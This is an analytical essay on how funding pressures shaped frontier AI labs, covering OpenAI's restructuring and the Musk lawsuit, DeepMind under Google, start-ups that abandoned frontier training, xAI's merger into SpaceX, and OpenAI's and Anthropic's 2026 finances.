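Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, which brought OpenAI closer to a large corporation. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), Brockman said that OpenAI would license some technology to fund its work on AGI, but wouldn't license anything if that was contrary to its mission. Kahn noted that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

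By October 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI had also conceded a licence covering any models that reached AGI.

OpenAI became less open over the same years, but money explains less of this. Before OpenAI had anything to sell, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to start "being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. By then OpenAI was selling access to its models, which gave it a financial reason to keep its methods secret.

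### From capped returns to ordinary shares

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's cap on investor returns had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but required conventional equity at the scale it now needed. It proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the non-profit pursued charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan, describes the proposed non-profit as entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

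After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI had to give up part of the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the non-profit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). Investors still got ordinary shares, but Altman gave a different reason for this from the one OpenAI had given in December. He wrote that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Both reasons may be true, since investors can more easily refuse a cap when they have other AGI companies to choose from.

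OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The investor in the earlier example, whose stake earned $3 billion, would now keep all of it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion and announced that the non-profit would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The non-profit also got a veto on new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

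In return, the non-profit gave up much of its claim on the profits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts its new stake at 26 per cent, down from most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent. On paper, the non-profit kept more of its control than of its profits, largely because two public officials had the power to insist that it keep control.

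### Did OpenAI abandon its purpose?

Musk thinks the need for money changed OpenAI. He sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and enriched themselves by moving OpenAI to a structure with a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the non-profit, remove both men and undo the restructuring.

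Other critics have less at stake than Musk, who owns a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried in December 2024 that a well-funded non-profit would give the business too much leeway to become a "normal company". Fortune (2026) reported in March that the non-profit had significantly scaled back its own activities after 2019.

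OpenAI replies that it changed its structure because it had no other way to pay for its mission. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), its lawyers argued in court that developing advanced AI takes billions of dollars in computing resources and long-term investment, and that no binding agreement required the company to stay purely non-profit. They also pointed out that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company.

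On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its findings and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided which side was right about the mission. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, but their expert opinion was not a ruling.

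Musk said he would appeal. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes his complaint that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". On 26 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still reported the May defeat as the outcome. The article also reports that a trial is expected in March 2027 on a separate claim by Musk's companies that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market.

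Much of the disagreement between Musk and OpenAI is about what counts as OpenAI's purpose. Musk includes the non-profit form and the absence of private gain, and OpenAI gave up a good deal of both. OpenAI counts only the goal of AGI that benefits everyone. Neither side claims that OpenAI stopped trying to build AGI.

OpenAI's claim that it had no other way is harder to accept in full, because it did not have to stay at the frontier. In 2019 it estimated that AGI would take around $10 billion. In May 2025 Altman wrote that making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Donors could hardly have covered even the $10 billion, so OpenAI is probably right that a pure non-profit could not have stayed at the frontier. But a smaller OpenAI could have worked on safety or on advising governments, a course its founders rejected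 in their Charter. In January 2018 Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because its duty should be to humanity.

### DeepMind sells first

DeepMind's founders accepted the kind of deal that OpenAI's founders refused. Demis Hassabis, who started DeepMind in 2010, was unusually open about wanting to build AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him saying so at a conference in San Francisco that August. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis has since said in interviews that raising money took up too much of his time and that Google's computers would help him reach his goal sooner.

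Google then paid for years of research that made little money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, for 2020, but nearly all its revenue came from other companies in the group, so the profit is little evidence that it could have survived alone. During these years it built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An independent start-up would have struggled to fund either for so long.

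Hassabis and his co-founders still sought to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference, and he spent several years trying to spin it off or at least make it more independent, ten people familiar with his career at Google told Reuters (2025). One of the founders' ideas was to use a legal structure common among non-profits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

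TechStory points out that DeepMind was asking for non-profit status while making heavy losses, which can't have helped its bargaining position. Google had no need to agree, and DeepMind had no other funder ready to cover several hundred million pounds a year.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined lab's main task became Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. A shortage of money can't explain the merger, since Google's parent, Alphabet, had made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described it as a move to keep from falling behind. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, around that time that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their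 tanks on Google's lawn.

DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as its chief executive and became Alphabet's chief scientist. The lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California and reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three of the lab's engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was partly absorbing it into the rest of the company, although a Google spokesperson said Hassabis's new role was an expanded one. Hassabis wrote in his memo to staff that he had been working towards AGI his whole life. Selling to Google gave DeepMind's founders the money to pursue AGI, but it also gave Google the power to decide how much else the lab would do.

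### Did safety research lose out to products?

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint that OpenAI's commercial work had displaced safety work. He co-led the company's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, but people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team never received that much.

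Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Brockman followed with a longer statement on behalf of them both, defending OpenAI's record and promising more testing and continued safety research. Neither said how much compute the team had received, so outsiders can't check Leike's central claim. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had been in a good position to know whether it was true.

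OpenAI started selling products in 2020 to raise capital, and by 2024 those products were competing with safety researchers for the same chips. Money was part of the cause, because managers would not have had to choose between the two if OpenAI had been able to buy all the computing power it wanted.

Competition probably did more than the need for money to set the pace. *Book review* relays Mallaby's account that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Google had plenty of money, yet its managers also turned their AI lab towards products soon after ChatGPT appeared. If a lack of money had been the main reason for the rush, Google should have felt much less pressure than OpenAI.

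This makes it hard to predict how safety research would fare if funding tightened. Managers short of cash would have more reason to protect work that brings in revenue, and safety research usually brings in less than a new model does. But if every lab were short of money at once, the race between them might also slow, which would remove some of the pressure Leike complained about.

### Two labs that found someone to pay

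OpenAI and DeepMind both kept the goal of AGI while giving up much else, but they are a biased sample because people study them for having become leading labs. A lab that ran short of money in 2018 and turned into a consultancy would have drawn less attention.

Neither lab ever had to manage without a backer, but both had to choose which terms to accept. DeepMind had Google, while OpenAI had Hoffman and later Microsoft, and turned down the Tesla offer. Their histories are therefore good evidence that founders will give up openness, ownership or their distance from products before they give up on AGI, but much weaker evidence about what founders would do if nobody offered them funding.

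The sums were also tiny by today's standards. In 2017, Sutskever wanted $18 million for a year's worth of extra GPUs, an amount OpenAI now burns in less than four hours. One rich friend could cover the payroll then, and a single company could rescue the lab with a fraction of one year's profit. Very few organisations could rescue OpenAI that way today.

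## Labs that sold themselves or stopped training frontier models

Between March and August 2024, three American AI start-ups lost their founders to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All three stopped competing to train the best models, and companies in Germany and China also pulled back around the same time or soon after. Several of these companies had raised more money than OpenAI had at the same age, so including them helps correct the bias of looking only at labs that succeeded.

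### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who had earlier covered OpenAI's payroll. Their goal, "a personal intelligence for everyone", was vaguer than AGI, but they still trained their own large models to pursue it. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. Less than a year later, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving for Microsoft and that the company would now adapt models for business customers.

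The announcement describes this as a huge opportunity and does not mention a shortage of money. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free, and the company would probably have needed another very large funding round to keep up with OpenAI. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer trying to build the next generation of models.

Adept was more open about money. It raised $350 million in 2023, at a valuation above $1 billion, to build AI agents that could operate ordinary office software. When its chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders left for Amazon in June 2024, the company said that pursuing both "useful general intelligence" and a product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising", according to AWSInsider (2024). It would instead use the models it already had. *Amazon Onboards Adept* adds that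 the company had explored an outright sale to several potential buyers, including Meta.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI with the aim of "personalized superintelligence", and it became known for chatbots that play characters. Both founders returned to Google in August 2024. The company gave two explanations for its move away from training frontier models. It first announced that many more pre-trained models had become available, so it could rely more on other firms' models and put its effort into the product (quoted in Willison, 2024). A couple of months later, its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and very hard to finance even on a large start-up's budget (reported in Durán, *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*).

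Both explanations are plausible, and they reinforce each other. When a start-up can get a good model cheaply, it has less reason to spend heavily on building its own, and its investors have less reason to fund the work.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

All three companies stayed legally independent. The larger company got most of what it wanted without buying the start-up, usually in four steps:

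1. It pays for a licence to the start-up's models. The licence is non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for this, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.
2. It offers jobs to the people it wants, and the start-up agrees not to take legal action over the hiring. Microsoft's total payment was $650 million, which leaves about $30 million for this part. It hired most of Inflection's 70 staff.
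3. The start-up's investors get money back. Character.AI's investors sold their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024).
4. The start-up appoints a new chief executive and carries on with whatever money, staff and products it has left.

Critics say large companies use this structure to avoid merger review. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft denied this. The US Federal Trade Commission began looking into whether the Inflection deal was meant to get around the disclosure rules. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it.

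A start-up can keep most of its staff in such a deal and still be unable to pursue AGI. Only about a fifth of Character.AI's employees went to Google. But Perella described a company split between people who wanted to train the most advanced models possible and people who had come for the consumer product, and the founders who left had been the source of the AGI ambition. The deal left the company with enough money for 18 months, which was plenty to run a chatbot with 20 million monthly users, but Perella had already said that it couldn't afford frontier training. In 2025 a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had given up on AGI, as Futurism reports.

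The researchers continued to work on advanced AI at larger companies. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand describes the licence as a way to help Google build Gemini, and as unrelated to his company's own plans. Luan and his co-founders joined Amazon's AGI group. Suleyman and Simonyan at first worked on consumer products at Microsoft, including its AI assistant, Copilot, but in November 2025 Suleyman announced a team there to build what he called humanist superintelligence.

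These companies stopped pursuing AGI when money got tight, but some of their best researchers moved to places with far more compute and continued there. This shift probably did little to slow AI progress overall, and may have sped it up. That outcome depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google being rich and eager to hire in 2024.

### Retreats in Germany and China

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was often described as Europe's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, but German media later reported that only about €110 million was investment in shares and that much of the rest was research grants and expected orders. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including other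 firms' models. It kept doing research and released a small model of its own, but stopped trying to match the largest general models.

01.AI retreated from a much stronger position. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google's China business, founded it in 2023 to make AGI accessible and beneficial to everyone. Within eight months, investors valued it at more than $1 billion. In October 2024 its model Yi-Lightning came sixth on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Lee said the model had cost only about $3 million to train. Three months later he confirmed that 01.AI would stop pursuing the very largest models, because only big technology companies could keep paying for them. Many of the people who had trained its models moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, one of its investors. By March 2025, 01.AI was selling business software built around DeepSeek's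 models.

Baichuan, founded by the search-engine entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan, also started in 2023, aiming to become China's OpenAI. It raised $300 million that year and about 5 billion yuan ($690 million) in 2024. It is therefore very unlikely to have run out of money when it turned to medicine in 2025 and cut back its other business lines. It still trains medical models, but it built one of them, Baichuan-M2, on a free model from Alibaba.

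DeepSeek's success made this kind of retreat easier to justify. It released strong models for anyone to use in December 2024 and January 2025, just as its Chinese rivals were deciding whether to spend more on their own. The free models greatly helped companies that mainly wanted to sell applications, but they were a serious problem for any company that wanted investors to pay for training a rival model.

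### Labs that kept going

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, faced the same problem but kept training general frontier models, while 01.AI and Baichuan gave them up to concentrate on customers. It cut back sharply on advertising its chatbot, Kimi, and put more effort into its models. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, one of the strongest open models at the time. At the end of that year its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company had raised another $500 million, held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to go public.

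Zhipu and MiniMax raised more than $1 billion between them by listing on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026, although neither was close to making a profit. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, more than eight times its revenue. It had also taken money from local governments in several Chinese cities. MiniMax earned much of its revenue from Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Unlike Character.AI, which had a similar product, MiniMax kept training its own general models.

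DeepSeek didn't have to raise money from investors until 2026, because High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang Wenfeng had founded earlier, paid for its chips and staff. Liang controlled both the lab and its source of money, a rare advantage among founders. In a 2024 interview, he said that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, but American restrictions on exporting advanced chips were.

Safe Superintelligence has gone further than any other lab to avoid commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and announced that it would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. It had raised $3 billion by late 2025 without selling anything. Sutskever argued that this money went further than it seemed, because larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused,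 and Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead.

The company had released no model by late 2025, so outsiders couldn't check how close it was to the frontier. Having no product lets it avoid the conflict that split Character.AI's staff, but also leaves it without revenue if investors lose patience.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI needed money and got it from SpaceX, another company Musk ran, which took it over in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Musk gave a different reason for the deal, writing that the world couldn't generate enough electricity on the ground for AI and that SpaceX could put data centres in orbit, an idea that Fortune (2026) called unproven. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion,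 but because Musk was on both sides, that figure is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

Three months later, SpaceX began renting much of xAI's computing capacity to Anthropic. The Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, had been built to train xAI's Grok models. Under the first terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all, for capacity that included about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. By October the two companies had raised the payments to the current $3.1 billion a month, with a maximum of $120.5 billion.

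Anthropic is committed to much less than the maximum total under its two agreements with SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the companies' filings and found that either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would be over by the end of May. It would then pay at most $18.6 billion for the six months from December 2026, about 15 per cent of the maximum total.

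SpaceX can take the capacity back on the same terms, and Musk said in May that the original short lease had been SpaceX's idea. A short lease would make sense if SpaceX expected to need the chips for its own models. But the earliest date for giving notice has since moved from August 2026 to January 2027, so SpaceX has accepted a longer wait in return for more income.

The rent has greatly improved the finances of SpaceX's AI business. In the third quarter of 2026 one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. That was two-thirds of the AI business's revenue of $7.56 billion. The business made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. But it spent $16.4 billion on capital investment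 that quarter, so it still relied heavily on money from the rest of SpaceX and its investors. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* describes the AI business as closer to a cloud provider than to an AI lab.

Frontier training continued, though. SpaceX said in its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its second Colossus site. It released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reports that he also admitted it was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass that model in two or three months. Musk's forecasts are often optimistic, but SpaceX wouldn't be paying for these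 training runs if it had given up on frontier models.

A lack of money doesn't explain xAI's lag very well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and that the chips there were poorly matched. The Chinese site 虎嗅网 reports in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) that eight xAI co-founders had left and that by mid-May the pretraining team had fewer than five members, down from more than 20 a year earlier. If these reports are right, xAI had more chips than it could use well. Renting them out was sensible, although a company that earns billions from its competitor's training may become less willing to take the chips back.

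### What separated those that stopped from those that did not

The table shows what each lab changed, with "given up" meaning that it stopped trying to train frontier general models.

| Lab | Pace | Methods | Owner | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Left the race | Adapts models for businesses | Independent, but most staff went to Microsoft | Given up |
| Adept | Left the race | Agents built on existing models | Independent, but founders went to Amazon | Given up |
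| Character.AI | Left the race | More use of outside models | Outside investors bought out; founders went to Google | Given up |
| Aleph Alpha | Left the race | Software for using AI models | No sale at the time | Given up |
| 01.AI | Left the race | Software built around DeepSeek's models | No sale; many trainers went to a joint lab with Alibaba | Given up |
| Baichuan | Left the general race | Medical models, partly built on Alibaba's | No sale | Narrowed to medicine |
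| Moonshot | Kept up | Less advertising, more model research | New investors | Kept |
| Zhipu | Kept up | More work for paying customers | Listed in Hong Kong | Kept |
| MiniMax | Kept up | Consumer apps alongside research | Listed in Hong Kong | Kept |
| DeepSeek | Kept up | Few products until 2026 | Founder keeps control | Kept |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No products | Refused a sale | Kept, as of late 2025 |
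| xAI | Fell behind | Rents out much of its compute | SpaceX | Kept |

The labs that stopped had not always raised less money than those that continued. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in a single round and stopped, while DeepSeek caught up with much richer rivals before it had any outside investors. Labs have also continued without much revenue, at least for a few years. Safe Superintelligence had none, and Zhipu's covered only a fraction of its research costs.

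A wealthy backer helps, but only if the backer wants that lab to continue. The owner of Lidl backed Aleph Alpha, and Alibaba backed both 01.AI and Baichuan. But Alibaba was also training its own Qwen models and didn't need either start-up to reach AGI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in a similar position in 2024, because the researchers they hired could work in their own labs. Liang and Musk, by contrast, were funding labs they controlled and whose goals they had chosen.

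A lab's distance from the frontier seems to affect whether it stops training frontier models more than its size does. Most of the labs that stopped had fallen behind or could get a model as good as their own from someone else. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all released competitive models in 2025, which gave new investors a reason to back them. The main exception is 01.AI, which stopped within months of being near the top of a public ranking. This suggests that managers sometimes stop because of what the next model will cost, even when the last one did well.

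It is hard to say how much of this was due to money, because labs that lagged technically usually also lacked money. Labs with weak models struggle to raise the funds they need to train better ones. xAI is the only lab here that clearly had plenty of money and still lagged, while 01.AI comes closest to having kept up technically but lacked money. Twelve labs are also too few to separate the effects of revenue, backers and technical progress, and some of those in the lower half of the table may still stop training frontier models.

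## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to harder financing in 2026

Most of the labs that gave up frontier training in 2024 and 2025 had raised little more than a billion dollars. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March alone, also found investors unwilling to give it as much as it wanted. It asked for less and postponed its stock-market listing, but still forecast much higher spending for 2027. Anthropic announced a delay to a training run that autumn, eleven days after the largest stock-market listing in history.

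### OpenAI settles for a smaller round

OpenAI's funding rounds had usually exceeded their targets since it released ChatGPT. The March round valued the company at $852 billion, and Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together promised $110 billion of the money. In September, OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* gives the starting valuation as $1.5 trillion, citing two investors.

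Investor demand fell short, and OpenAI cut its fundraising target to at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. By 6 November, investors had wired about $11 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites CNBC for a higher figure, $15 billion. At the start of December, OpenAI was still trying to raise the rest and had given investors more time to decide.

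Financing became harder partly because investors had begun to worry about how much technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure, and shares in Google, Meta and Nvidia fell. NDTV Profit also reports that the American midterm elections raised the prospect of new obstacles to building data centres.

OpenAI's accounts were also weaker than Anthropic's. In the third quarter OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.8 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) quotes an investor in both companies who thought their valuations should be more than 20 per cent apart. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was about 17 per cent below the valuation at which Anthropic listed. Some investors would probably have balked at OpenAI's valuation even in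 a good market.

OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled. Its booked revenue rose by about 50 per cent from the previous quarter. Annualised revenue can rise faster than booked revenue because it extrapolates a short recent period to a full year.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June and planned to go public in 2026, but it now aims for the first half of 2027. Altman attributed the delay to the need to make safety decisions without pressure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline converts the sums into Singapore dollars, $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. Earlier reports had only suggested this. If this is right, OpenAI delayed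 the much easier of the two conditions, and with it a payment nearly twice as large as the round it was struggling to fill.

### How long the money would last

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the original source of these figures, puts the 2026 figure roughly 80 per cent above OpenAI's earlier forecast. That implies a forecast of around $25 billion and an overrun of about $20 billion, which is about the size of the new round.

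At the average rate for 2026, the new money lasts as follows:

$45 billion ÷ 12 = $3.75 billion a month

$11 billion ÷ $3.75 billion = 2.9 months

$20 billion ÷ $3.75 billion = 5.3 months

OpenAI's spending rose faster in the second half of the year, so its current monthly burn is probably above the average and these runways are a little too long. But they also leave out the cash OpenAI already had, which makes them far too short as estimates of when it would run out of money. OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish its cash balance.

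The March round allows a rough estimate of OpenAI's cash at the end of November. Investors promised $87 billion, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. If they had paid all of it by then, and OpenAI had burned $3.75 billion a month since the start of April, it would have had $57 billion left, enough for another 15 months at that rate. This excludes the new round and any cash OpenAI held before March. The estimate could be well off because large investors often pay in instalments, but it suggests that OpenAI was not close to missing payroll.

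The longer-term need is much larger. Dina cites a July presentation in which OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, more than twice what the company raised in its record round. Free cash flow is roughly what a business has left after running costs and investment, so OpenAI would have to cover the shortfall from its reserves, investors and lenders.

### Anthropic raises more than it asked for

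Anthropic went to investors in the same weeks, with very different results. The valuation under discussion for its listing had fallen from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and at the low point some on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion. But buyers then ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 4.4 per cent in the week before trading began.

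Reports of how much Anthropic raised range from $81 billion to more than $100 billion because they include different share sales. The basic share offering brought in $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for shares sold by the co-founders. A private placement, in which chosen companies bought shares directly, added $26 billion. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks running the offering had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion. Excluding the co-founders' proceeds, the company raised almost $118 billion before fees.

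The private placement raised more than a fifth of the total, and its buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD. All four sell chips or cloud capacity to Anthropic, so some of their money will come back to them as payment for compute.

Anthropic had large reserves before it listed. Its prospectus shows $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The total of $131.7 billion had hardly changed by the end of September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more at the end of June. The proceeds of the listing would have brought Anthropic's reserves to about $250 billion, less fees and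 whatever it has spent since September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter, including pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash flow | About −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half |
| New money in November | $11 billion to $15 billion | Almost $118 billion before fees |
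| Valuation at which it raised the money | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic has ever lost on its operations. Excluding stock-based pay, OpenAI still lost $10.9 billion. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for Anthropic in the same quarter, a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures usually exclude stock-based pay, which would explain most of the difference from the $567 million loss.

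Anthropic's revenue also came close to covering its research costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. After the costs of serving customers, marketing and partner fees, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or roughly $10.8 billion in total. That covered the research compute, but not all the salaries and other costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes, but its second quarter was its first with an operating profit. If investors had stopped funding Anthropic in June 2026, it could have kept training at about the same scale.

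Anthropic could not have kept growing as planned. Press estimates in October put its compute contracts at around $800 billion, although nobody outside the company knows how much of this it must pay. Anthropic blacked out the total in its prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, cite a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic can cancel, such as its lease from SpaceX. Reuters had earlier reported, from a confidential draft, that the contracts came to at least $518 billion over a decade and that Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent of this whether or not it used the capacity. Its firm obligation would then be at least $414 billion.

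Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest contracts by stated amount will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the five contracts would exceed it by $36 billion a year. Anthropic's reserves would cover that gap for almost seven years, or considerably less time if they also had to cover salaries and partner fees.

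Anthropic's growth could plausibly stall. Its revenue rose by about 150 per cent between the first and second quarters, but by only 45 per cent between the second and third. Understanding AI leaves open whether that was a pause or the first sign that customers have most of what they want, and concludes that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if growth slows further. Easy financing in 2026 has made funding for Anthropic's research more secure for the next few years, but has also let the company sign contracts that would be hard to pay for in a later slump.

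### OpenAI's plans and products

OpenAI has changed its compute plans twice since late 2025, both times before the autumn squeeze. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. OpenAI raised this figure to $856 billion in a July presentation, which the Financial Times described in September. The presentation's cash-flow forecast runs from 2026 to 2030, and the compute figure probably covers the same years.

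| Plan | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Probably to 2030 | $171 billion |

The total fell by 57 per cent between November and February, but much of the fall came from counting fewer years. The yearly average fell by only 31 per cent, and the July plan almost restored it. The totals also aren't quite comparable, because the first was the value of the deals OpenAI had announced and the other two are forecasts of its spending. Financing concerns may still have contributed to the February cut, since investors were already asking how OpenAI could afford $1.4 trillion, although they gave it $122 billion a month after the cut.

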